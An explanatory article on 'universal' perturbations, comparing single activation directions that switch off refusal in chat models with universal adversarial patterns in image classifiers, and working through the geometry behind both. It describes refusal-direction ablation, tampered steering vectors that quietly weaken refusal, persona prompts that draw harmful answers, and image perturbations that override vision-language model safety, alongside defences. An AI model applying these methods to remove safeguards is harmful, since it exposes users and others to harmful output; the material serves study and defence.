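# Universal perturbations and refusal: when one activation direction overrides safety training in language models

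## What is an input-agnostic activation perturbation, and who could apply one?

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that alters a model's decision on most inputs of a given kind. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "teapot" to a photograph. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) added a single faint pattern to natural images and found that it changed the label on most of them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported a similar-looking effect in chat models, which compute long lists of numbers, called activations, as they turn a question into an answer. In each of the 13 open models they studied, they found a single direction in the activations that switches refusal off or on across many requests.

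An input-agnostic activation perturbation changes a model's activations instead of its input, and uses the same vector or direction for every input. The refusal finding is the best-known case. The vision finding has years of theory and attempted defences behind it. Whether all of that work also applies to refusal depends on how similar the two phenomena are, and several differences are clear without running any experiments.

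### Refusal as a learned decision

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to behave as an assistant. Refusal training is part of the second stage. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic form, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model learns what to decline from these examples rather than from a written rule, and it learns some wrong cues too. Harmless phrases that happen to occur in the harmful examples also come to trigger refusal, so the trained model refuses some innocent requests, a side effect called over-refusal.

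Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests in several ways. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three of them on three models of eight or nine billion parameters: imitating sample answers, imitating answers that include reasoning for the safety decision, and preference optimisation, in which the model learns to favour better answers over worse ones. The choice of method, and not only the data, changed how the models computed refusal internally, which is a reason to be cautious about general claims about refusal in language models.

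The comparison with image classifiers also assumes that the model chooses between two classes, refuse and comply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) confirms that OpenAI long trained ChatGPT's models this way and shows that the results could be crude. For example, o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks material, but refused a request for the same information in slightly blunter words. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety and multiplied the two scores, so an unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. A model trained this way can give general, non-operational guidance, which is neither a refusal nor full compliance. The two-class assumption still holds reasonably well for plainly malicious requests, but less well for questions with both legitimate and harmful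 uses.

### Activations as points in a space

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, and that vector passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised a useful way to see what happens next. Every layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. They call this running sum the residual stream. In the usual design each layer makes two additions for each token:

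- x̃ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)
- new x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, information stays there unless a later layer removes it. An outside edit at one layer can therefore affect all the computation that follows.

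The activation at a given layer and token is this vector. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these entries fix a point in a space with one dimension per entry, where distance, length and direction still apply. Elhage and colleagues point out that no single axis of the space has to mean anything. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and get identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful individual entries.

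Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction by running a model on harmful and harmless requests, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean. The resulting vector points from the harmless mean to the harmful mean, and its length is the distance between them. The refusal boundary is the set of points in the same space where the model is equally likely to refuse or comply. These definitions don't guarantee that the refusal direction is the shortest way across that boundary.

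*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family that replaces the single running vector with a widened residual stream, in effect several parallel vectors per token that the layers mix. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such designs. Findings about refusal directions come mainly from single-stream models.

### Three ways to move a point

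A steering vector is a fixed vector that someone adds to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. Adding one is the simplest operation, and the closest to how universal perturbations are added to images in vision. In two dimensions, adding (−2, 0) to the activation x = (3, 4) gives (1, 4). Every other activation moves by the same amount in the same direction, so the cloud of activations keeps its shape.

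Directional ablation removes an activation's component along one direction and leaves the rest alone. With r for the direction, scaled to length 1, the formula is

x′ = x − (r · x) r

where r · x measures how far x extends along r. For x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0) that component is 3, and ablation gives (0, 4). A point at (6, 4) would also land on (0, 4), after a move twice as long. Ablation flattens the cloud: afterwards no two points differ along r at all.

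A broader family of perturbations lies between these two. They move the activation along a fixed direction by an amount that varies with the input. Ablation is one example, where the amount cancels the activation's existing component along the direction. The protective method in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) is another. If an activation's component along a chosen direction is below a threshold, the method raises it to that threshold. The direction runs between other personas and the model's usual assistant persona, and the threshold keeps the model from drifting too far from the assistant persona.

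Three sample points show how the operations come apart.

| Starting point | Add (−2, 0) | Ablate along (1, 0) | Floor of 0 along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) |
| (6, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 4) | (6, 4) |
| (−1, 4) | (−3, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Suppose this toy model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. The fixed vector moves the first point across the boundary but leaves the second on the refusing side. Ablation moves both across, because it shifts each point as far as its own coordinate requires. A successful ablation therefore shows that one direction works for many inputs, but it is weaker evidence for a universal *vector* than it may seem, because the distance may differ from input to input. In one vision experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise kept the direction of the perturbation fixed and chose, for each image, the smallest multiple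 that changed the label.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, also object to ablation's use of zero as the neutral value, because typical activations often lie far from the origin and a component of zero need not mean that a concept is absent. If harmless requests average a first coordinate of 1, then (0, 4) may never occur in normal use. Their method instead resets the component to a reference value taken from real examples, which in the toy space sends both (3, 4) and (6, 4) to (1, 4). In one recurrent network, an architecture unlike that of most chat models, plain ablation produced gibberish, while the corrected version produced readable text.

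*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane and treats both addition and ablation as special cases of rotation. The conditional steering in *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses an input-agnostic direction, but whether it intervenes depends on the input, because the activation must first resemble a preselected pattern.

### From changed labels to lost refusals

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state the vision definition in two lines. Let x be an image from some distribution, k(x) the label that the classifier gives it, and v the perturbation. Then v is universal if

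1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, that is, its size stays within a limit ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, that is, the label changes with probability at least 1 − δ

The researcher chooses both numbers. The paper set ξ at 2,000 when measuring Euclidean length, which is 4 percent of the average image length of about 50,000. When it measured the largest change to any single pixel value instead, it set the limit at 10, which is 4 percent of the typical maximum of about 250. Both limits keep the pattern barely noticeable to a person, as intended.

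One can write a counterpart for refusal. Take a distribution of harmful requests that the unmodified model refuses, and let T be an operation on activations, such as adding a vector or ablating a direction. T is universal for refusal if

1. ‖T(h) − h‖ / ‖h‖ is at most ρ on average over the activations h that it edits
2. with probability at least 1 − δ, the edited model gives a harmful and coherent answer to a request from the distribution

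The probability in the second line is the compliance rate. The two definitions look like siblings, but three things changed in the translation.

In vision, any change of label counts toward the fooling rate, even when the perturbation corrects a classifier that had mislabeled a cat as a dog. For refusal, only a change from refusing to complying counts. Arditi and colleagues also made models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, but that is a different failure and harms different people. A theorem that guarantees some change of decision for most inputs is therefore a weaker result for refusal than for images.

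The second change is that the output can become incoherent. An image classifier always returns a label, however distorted the picture, but a language model perturbed too strongly produces nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Arditi and colleagues dealt with this by scoring every reply twice, once for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once for harmful content, using a separate safety classifier. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each reply and told it to count nonsense as safe. In human checks, the judge was right about 94 percent of the replies it had marked harmful.

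Under that scoring rule, a stronger perturbation can lower the success rate, as Korznikov and colleagues saw in one of their models. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the same pattern for personality traits. Their expression rose and then fell as steering strength increased, while the text's coherence fell throughout. The fooling rate used in vision has no such penalty, because a ruined image still counts as a success if its label changes.

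The limit ξ was originally meant to keep a perturbation small enough for people to overlook. People don't look at activations, so limiting the size of a change to them needs another reason, and the natural one is to avoid damaging the model's output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the ratio in the first line above, the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation, and finds that larger values more often go with unstable or degenerate text. In the toy example, the original activation (3, 4) has length 5, so the ratio is 0.4 for adding (−2, 0) and 0.6 for ablating that direction.

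Perturbation strength has to be measured relative to activation length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) observes that activation lengths vary considerably with depth and between model families, so the same absolute strength could be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. That paper scales the added vector to the length of each individual activation, so the size of the perturbation differs from token to token. Korznikov and colleagues instead scale it to the average activation length at a layer, which keeps the vector identical for every input, so only their method adds a fixed vector in the strict sense.

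Even a good ratio describes only part of the intervention. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer but ablated it at every layer, and no single number measures the two on the same scale. It may be better to treat size as a rough stand-in and measure side effects directly by checking whether the edited model still answers ordinary questions as well as before.

### Who can reach the activations

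*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) uses the term latent-space attack for a change that an adversary makes to a model's hidden activations. The adversary needs access to those activations, which most people who use chat models don't have.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can read and alter every activation, and can switch off any monitor the developer supplied with the model. Only protections built into the weights could still work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists steering, fine-tuning, model editing and pruning as forms of tampering that evaluators should test, and finds that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no such tests. Since the same person could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, an activation perturbation adds less to what they can do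 than it might seem. It matters more for what it reveals about how the model computes refusal.

Customers of hosted steering services have a narrower form of access. Neuronpedia's *Steering*, a help page for a public interpretability site, describes three methods available to users: adding a vector, rescaling the component along it, and capping that component. Users can also upload their own vectors. The operator keeps the weights and can choose which models to offer, refuse certain vectors or screen the output. Defenders lose these controls once the weights are on someone else's machine. The market for such services is unsettled. In 2024 the company Goodfire pitched steering to engineers as a way to adjust a model's style for different customers with sliders, but it deprecated its demonstration interface and API in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable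 and Expressive AI Engineering*.

A third party can alter a model's activations without access to the user's computer by supplying the steering vector that the user applies. People already publish steering vectors for popular open models. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that a supplier can tamper with the example texts used to compute a vector so that it does its advertised, harmless job but also weakens refusal. The person who applies the perturbation is the victim in this case. Testing the vector on ordinary requests gives little protection because it behaves as promised on most of them, so a careful user also has to test it on harmful requests.

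Aidakhmetov and colleagues used the same geometry for defence, removing the refusal component from the suspect vector before anyone used it. They applied the ablation formula once to the vector instead of to the activations. On average, this closed 82 percent of the gap in harmful compliance between tampered and clean vectors, and it barely changed the advertised effect. They also tested a related check, which rejects vectors too closely aligned with the loss of refusal, against an adaptive attack recomputed to account for the defence. At their main threshold, the attack kept only 3 percent of its original gain. The adaptive test covered a single pairing of model and behaviour, and the study used only two models of at most eight billion parameters, so the result is encouraging but not settled.

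An ordinary chat user can influence a model's activations only by typing. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove by a counting argument that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the internal state that steering produces. Prompts are discrete, so the states they can reach are isolated points, and a steered activation almost always falls between them. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a successful attack on activations does not by itself show that a text-only user could do the same.

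That conclusion is sound, but the theorem covers only exact equality. A prompt might still reach a nearby state or cross the refusal boundary elsewhere. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that common steering methods do not match the effect of prompts inside a model, which varies in size from token to token. Either way, text-only users can get past refusal. *The Assistant Axis* reports that prompts assigning a suitable persona to three models drew harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the same kind of question was asked without a persona.

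## What did image classifiers show about universal perturbations?

By 2016 researchers could fool an image classifier by making a tiny change to a photograph, but they had to compute a new change for each photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether a single change could work on nearly all photographs. They tested this on six networks that were then among the best at sorting photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard research dataset.

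### One pattern, 50,000 images

For each network, the researchers computed a perturbation on 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 other images. The procedure starts with a blank pattern and goes through the training images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the procedure moves on to the next image. Otherwise, it finds the smallest extra change that would push the image across a decision boundary, adds that change to the pattern, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit. After several passes, the pattern changes the labels of most of the images.

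This succeeded on all six networks, although nothing guarantees that it will. The push that one image needs could cancel the push that another needs, and the size limit rules out adding up thousands of separate pushes. These are the fooling rates on the 50,000 test images, with each limit set at about 4 percent of a typical image's size.

| Network | Limit on largest pixel change | Limit on Euclidean length |
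|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The rates on the original 10,000 images were within 2.5 percentage points of these, so the perturbations' effect was not limited to those images. Using fewer images weakened the effect, but a perturbation computed from 500 still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 percent of the test set, even though at least half of the 1,000 classes had no example among the 500. The perturbations also fooled networks they were not computed for, though less often, and retraining a network on perturbed images only partly protected it.

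The wrong labels also followed a pattern. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in each cluster pointed to the same label. Nobody had chosen these labels in advance. The researchers guessed that the labels occupy large regions of image space, which makes them easy to reach from many different images.

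Shuffling the order of the images also produced five different universal perturbations for GoogLeNet. They had a similar texture, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so 0.1 means an angle of at least about 84 degrees. Image classifiers therefore have many nearly unrelated directions that cause misclassification, whereas Arditi and colleagues described a single refusal direction in each chat model.

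### Why a random vector fails

The universal perturbation's effect on CaffeNet depended on its direction as well as its size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this by comparing perturbations of equal Euclidean length. At a length of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85 percent of the images, while random vectors fooled it on 10 percent. A perturbation computed for a single image, the sum of many such perturbations, and the average of all the images also did much worse than the universal perturbation.

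How long would a random vector have to be? Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already worked this out. Take an image at distance r from a flat boundary, and let n be the boundary's normal vector, scaled to length 1. Moving a distance t along some other unit vector v brings the image closer to the boundary by t(n · v). It reaches the boundary when

t = r / (n · v)

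If v points along n, then n · v = 1 and the distance is r. If v is random in a space of d dimensions, most of the movement runs parallel to the boundary. The squares of the d components of v add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the component along n is typically about 1/√d. The image then has to move about √d × r, where √d is roughly 400 for the ImageNet networks.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that the rule still holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and they tested a more general version on real networks. In this version, the perturbation is the best vector in a random subspace of m dimensions, and the required length should be about √(d/m) × r, or 10r when m is one hundredth of d. On two ImageNet networks, the average measured length was 4 percent above that prediction.

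Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that √d × r, the length a random vector needs to cross a decision boundary, is about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. This implies that r, the shortest distance to a boundary, is about 50. Their universal perturbation had a length of 2,000, which is forty times the shortest distance for one image but a tenth of the length a random vector would need. Random vectors still changed the classification of 10 percent of images, presumably because those images were unusually close to a boundary.

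An 85 percent fooling rate on new images, with a fixed vector of length about 2,000, is very hard to explain unless the boundaries near different images share some of their orientation. If those boundaries faced in unrelated directions, even a carefully chosen vector would work no better on new images than a random one, which needs a length of about 20,000. The test has to use new images because a vector can always be tuned slightly towards a finite set of known boundaries.

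### The shared directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then looked for this shared orientation directly. For many images, they computed the shortest perturbation that changes the image's label. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the normal vector there. They scaled these vectors to length 1 and used them as the columns of a matrix.

The singular values of this matrix measure how strongly its columns concentrate along perpendicular directions, sorted from the strongest to the weakest. A classifier with two classes and a flat boundary would have all its normal vectors on one line, and so only one non-zero singular value. The singular values of a matrix of random unit vectors decline slowly, but CaffeNet's declined quickly, which means most of its normal vectors lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

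If the subspace of the top 100 directions explains universal perturbations, even a random vector from it should fool the classifier fairly often. The researchers drew a random vector of length 2,000 from this subspace and tested it on images they had not used to build the matrix. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for a random vector from the whole space.

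That figure may be closer than it looks to the maximum for a random vector. A random vector is as likely to point away from a boundary as towards it, so with a single flat boundary it would fool the classifier on at most about half the images on average. This limit is rough because photographs have several boundaries nearby. The full procedure exceeds it by choosing the direction, and which way to move along it, to fool the classifier on as many images as possible.

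A subspace of this kind would also explain the other findings, because it can contain many nearly perpendicular solutions and a few hundred images can be enough to locate it. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found support for this inside the networks. They computed the input changes that a hidden layer amplifies most and used them as perturbations. Perturbations computed from only 64 images had fooling rates above 60 percent on 50,000 images.

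### Do the perturbations work as features?

The geometry doesn't explain why training makes so many boundaries face the same way. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, traced the shared directions to classification itself. They selected directions in which the boundary bends sharply and moved images along them. In one small network, adding faint diamond stripes turned a deer into a "frog", and it did the same to other images with little regard for what they showed. The score for a class behaved roughly like a sum of two separate parts:

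score(x) ≈ G(component of x along the direction) + H(everything else in x)

If the parts are separate, a large enough change in G outweighs H for nearly any image. Jetley and colleagues also kept only the components of images along the most curved directions, and the networks could often classify about as well as before with relatively few of them. The directions that fool a network are therefore largely the ones it relies on, so discarding them lowers accuracy. When the researchers shrank the images for the network AlexNet from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 58 to 48 percent.

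In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) proposed a competing explanation that doesn't rely on boundaries. They argued that a universal perturbation is itself a strong feature and that the image acts as noise. To test this, they used the scores a network computes for each class before it chooses a label. They recorded these scores for the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two combined, then measured whether the image's scores or the perturbation's scores correlated better with the combined scores.

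They first tested the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the classifier gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the correlations identified the right one 96 percent of the time. They then computed a universal perturbation that pushes images towards the label "sea lion". When they added it to an image, the scores for the sum correlated strongly with the perturbation's scores and hardly at all with the image's. A universal perturbation without a chosen target label dominated less. When the perturbation was computed for a single image, the image's own features remained stronger.

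If photographs are only background noise, it should matter little which ones are used to compute a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues used three unrelated photo collections in place of ImageNet, and the perturbations were only slightly less effective. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, though, so the background apparently has to resemble natural photographs.

In *Dominant Patterns* (2021), Ye, Qin and colleagues deliberately searched for a faint pattern that makes a classifier give the same output whatever image it is added to. Their pattern for VGG-19 made the network label 93 percent of test images, drawn from all 1,000 classes, "common iguana". Across seven networks, patterns of this kind had fooling rates of 90 to 97 percent. The researchers also tracked the perturbed images through VGG-19 layer by layer. The internal features gradually came to resemble those of the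 pattern instead of those of the photograph, and this shift was complete before the final classification stage.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that magnified universal perturbations contain patches people can recognise, such as bird shapes in a perturbation towards "bird". Universal perturbations also keep some of their effect when shifted sideways, while perturbations made for single images drop to chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels.

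The recognisable features in universal perturbations seem to reveal rather little about what is in a photograph, even though networks respond to them strongly. Park and colleagues perturbed a set of images towards randomly chosen classes and relabelled them to match, so that only the perturbations carried information about the labels. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs from ten classes, where guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. Networks trained on single-image perturbations scored up to 74.5 percent, while those trained on universal ones reached only 23.2 percent. Accuracy also fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, to 34.3 percent for 16 images and 19.1 percent for 256.

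*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, lists the boundary account, the account of Jetley and colleagues and the dominant-feature account. They are largely compatible, since a feature that outweighs most images would make the boundaries near those images face the same way and would also produce dominant labels. The dominant-feature account gives researchers a reason to ask what the refusal direction in a language model represents, for instance whether a request is harmful. The direction need not represent anything under the boundary account, as long as it crosses the boundary from most starting points.

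### Universal perturbations in current models

The networks of 2016 are now obsolete, but newer models have the same weakness. Many models that answer questions about images process them with CLIP, a family of image encoders trained to match pictures with captions. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed single perturbations that disrupt many CLIP encoders and the vision-language models built on them, across different datasets and tasks. They limited pixel changes to 12 out of 255, close to the limit of 10 in the original experiment. The perturbations became more effective as the pool of encoders used to compute them grew from 16 to 32 and then 64. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) addresses a harder problem, computing a perturbation on open encoders that makes closed commercial models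 respond to any picture as if it were one chosen target image.

According to *VisInject* (2026), recent work reports that universal perturbations override the safety training of small open vision-language models 60 to 80 percent of the time, but such figures can mix cases where the model's answer merely changes with cases where the attacker's intended text appears in it. The paper scored the two separately on 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models. The fooling rate used for image classifiers in 2016 also didn't distinguish between a changed label and the label an attacker wanted.

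Newer experiments also refine the claim that the perturbation drowns out the image. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a single perturbation that makes a vision-language model give a different preselected answer for each kind of image. On a Qwen model, it succeeded 93 percent of the time with two preselected answers and 66 percent with five. The perturbation can be a visible frame around the picture, so these results are not directly comparable with those for faint patterns.

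Li and colleagues describe the mechanism with an approximation. If φ(x) is the internal representation of an image x, and δ is the perturbation, then

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(δ) + Jx

where J is a matrix that describes how the representation responds to small changes near δ. The first term is the same for every image and moves them all to a distant region. The second depends on the image and spreads them out again within that region. In a LLaVA model, the perturbation on its own landed at the centre of the perturbed images, as the first term predicts, and the images around it still formed separate groups by content. So even a dominant perturbation can leave much of the image's information in place.

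In models that take several images at once, an attacker who controls only some of the images can disrupt the whole answer. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, designed perturbations that draw the model's attention towards the altered images while it processes the clean ones. These perturbations can also disrupt models that were not used to compute them.

The closest counterpart to refusal may be in SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever object a user names. Its output depends on a yes-or-no decision about whether the named concept is present, much as a language model's output depends on whether it refuses. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) identifies this decision as a weak point and attacks it with one perturbation that works across concepts.

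## What geometry makes one direction work on most inputs?

The 2016 experiments suggested that the decision boundaries near different photographs share some of their orientation, but didn't establish how much they must share for a universal perturbation to exist, or how long the perturbation has to be. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved two theorems about these questions. The first treats the boundary near each image as flat. The second allows the boundary to curve, and guarantees much shorter perturbations if the boundary curves towards most images along the same directions.

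Both theorems use the same unit of length. For an image x, let r(x) be the shortest vector from x to the decision boundary. This vector is normal to the boundary at the point where it reaches it. To simplify the formulas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assume that r(x) has length 1 for every image, so a perturbation of length 5 is five times as long as the shortest one that changes an image's label.

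### Flat boundaries

When the boundary is flat, all that matters about a perturbation v is how far it goes along r(x). The image reaches the boundary when

r(x) · v = 1

If r(x) = (1, 0), the vector (1, 5) just reaches the boundary, but (0.5, 100) falls short even though it is almost twenty times as long.

To cross the boundaries near many images, v needs a large enough component along many normal vectors at once. This is easier if those vectors crowd into a few dimensions. Let S be a subspace with m dimensions, and suppose that for nearly every image the part of r(x) inside S has length at least 1 − ξ. If ξ is 0, the normal vectors lie entirely in S. Let δ be the share of images on which the perturbation may fail. The theorem guarantees a vector v, of length at most

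ρ = √(e m) / (δ (1 − ξ)),

such that either adding v or subtracting it changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. The constant e is about 2.718.

The network as a whole can be nonlinear, as long as moving each image a distance of at most ρ along its normal, in at least one of the two directions, changes the label. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so a classifier of very large images can have a short universal perturbation if its normal vectors lie in the same low-dimensional subspace.

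### A direction is weaker than a vector

The theorem guarantees only that either adding v or subtracting it changes the label, and which one works can depend on the input. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes, and each image is described only by its position along the normal, with the boundary at 0. Adding −2 moves an image at 1 to −1, which changes its label, but it moves an image at −1 to −3, deeper into its own class. Adding +2 changes the label of the second image but not the first.

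A fixed vector can therefore change the labels of at most one class. If the classes are equally common, that is at most half the images. The direction still works on every image if the sign is chosen separately for each.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this a universal direction, as opposed to a universal vector, which has the same sign for every image. The flat theorem guarantees only a universal direction, so it can't fully explain the 2016 perturbations, which were universal vectors.

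### A proof by random choice

The proof doesn't search for a good vector. It shows that a random one is good enough on average.

1. Draw v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S.
2. Fix one image. The part of r(x) outside S is perpendicular to v and contributes nothing to r(x) · v, so only the part inside S counts.
3. In m dimensions, the component of a random unit vector along any given line is typically about 1/√m. The probability that it is smaller than δ/√(e m) is at most δ. The length ρ is just large enough to turn a component of that size into a crossing, so v fails on this image with probability at most δ.
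4. This is true of nearly every image, so a random v succeeds on at least a share 1 − δ of them on average. At least one v must do as well as the average, and that v is the universal direction.

The argument also gives a recipe, since it implies that random vectors from the right subspace tend to work. That makes the theory testable.

### How loose is the bound?

The formula gives these lengths when the perturbation may fail on 10 percent of images (δ = 0.1) and the normal vectors lie entirely in the subspace (ξ = 0).

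| Dimensions of the shared subspace | Guaranteed length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 100 | 165 |
| 4,096 | 1,055 |

When all the normal vectors lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, a perturbation of length 52 is guaranteed to succeed on 90 percent of images. Random noise in 4,096 dimensions needs a length of 1,055 for the same guarantee (last row), which is about twenty times longer. Both lengths include a safety factor of 16.5 for the success rate. Fawzi and colleagues had shown in 2016 that random noise in d dimensions has to be about √d long, which is 64 in 4,096 dimensions, but that is a typical length with no guaranteed success rate, so it can't be compared directly with 52.

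The safety factor is larger than necessary. When m = 1, all the normal vectors lie on one line. A vector of length 1 along that line reaches every boundary if we can choose its sign, but the theorem gives a length of 16.5.

With m = 10, the length needed depends on how the normal vectors are arranged. If they point evenly in all directions within the subspace, no direction is better than any other, and a direct calculation gives a length of about 23 for a 90 percent success rate. If they point only along ten perpendicular axes, a vector with a component of 1 along each axis crosses every boundary, and its length is √10, or about 3.2. The theorem's length of 52 is enough in both cases. The theorem is useful less for its constant than for showing that the length grows with √m, where m can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

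The theorem applies directly to any linear classifier with L classes. It computes a score for each class from a weight vector, and the boundary between two classes is perpendicular to the difference between their weight vectors. All these differences lie in a space of at most L − 1 dimensions. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, that is nine dimensions out of 3,072. So every linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has a universal direction with a guaranteed length of about 49, regardless of its training.

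The flat theorem fits deep networks less well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the normal vectors to these networks' decision boundaries usually spread over more dimensions than there are classes, so the theorem only guarantees that a large perturbation will work. They regard the theorem as a partial explanation.

Flat boundaries seem able to account for the result of the 2016 test on CaffeNet, where a random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace of normal vectors fooled the network on nearly 38 percent of images. That vector was about 40 units long, so its component along a normal vector in the subspace would typically be 40/√100, or 4, with either sign. Such a component exceeds 1, the distance to the boundary assumed in this rough calculation, about 40 percent of the time. The close match is partly luck, since real images lie at different distances from the boundary and their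 normal vectors don't lie entirely in the subspace. Flat boundaries are a weaker explanation for random vectors that succeed well over half the time, since a random vector can cross a single flat boundary only about half the time.

### Boundaries that bend towards the image

Someone walking parallel to a straight wall never reaches it, but they will if the wall curves around them. In the same way, if a decision boundary curves towards an image, a perturbation can cross it without moving along the normal vector at all. One perturbation can therefore work on many images with different normal vectors, provided their boundaries curve around them along shared directions.

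To make this precise, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the boundary with a quadratic surface. They use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the difference between the scores of two classes. Then they look at the flat slice that contains r(x) and a candidate perturbation v. They assume that the boundary in this slice bends towards x at least as much as a number κ requires. Under this assumption, v changes the label whenever

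κ ‖v − r‖² + r · (v − r) ≥ 0

The paper's printed definition of the quadratic model has the inequality reversed, but its proof uses the version given here. Setting the perturbation v to 0 confirms the proof's version. The left side becomes κ − 1, which is negative for a gently curved boundary, so an unperturbed image keeps its label, as it should.

Rearranging the inequality shows what the assumption means. In the slice, every point that keeps the label of x lies inside a disc of diameter 1/κ, which touches the boundary at the point nearest to x. (A caption in the paper makes 1/κ the radius, but the formula makes it the diameter.) Take κ = 0.1. The disc is 10 units across, and the image sits 1 unit inside its edge. A perturbation at a right angle to r(x) leaves the disc after

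√(1/κ − 1) = 3

units. Beside a flat boundary, the same perturbation would never change the label.

The boundary's distance from the image limits how strongly it can bend. Its nearest point is 1 unit away, so everything within 1 unit of the image has the same label. The disc must therefore be at least 2 units across, so κ can't exceed 0.5.

### The theorem for curved boundaries

Now let S be an m-dimensional subspace in which, for nearly every image, all but a share β of the directions satisfy the disc condition with the same κ. The theorem guarantees a single vector, with the same sign for every image, that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images. Its length is at most

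ρ = √(2 log(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ,

where log is the natural logarithm. As before, the model of the boundary has to hold out to the distance ρ.

For κ = 0.1, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the first term is about 2.4 and the second about 3.2, so the guaranteed length is about 5.6. The flat theorem gives 165 for the same m and δ.

The second term, 1/√κ, is roughly the sideways distance to the edge of the disc. The first term allows for the chance that a random vector points partly away from the nearest boundary point. The disc extends much further in that direction, up to 9 units when κ = 0.1.

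The proof again draws a random vector from the subspace. If v is now a random unit vector and ρ is its length after scaling, the left side of the inequality becomes

κρ² + κ − 1 + (1 − 2κ) ρ (v · r)

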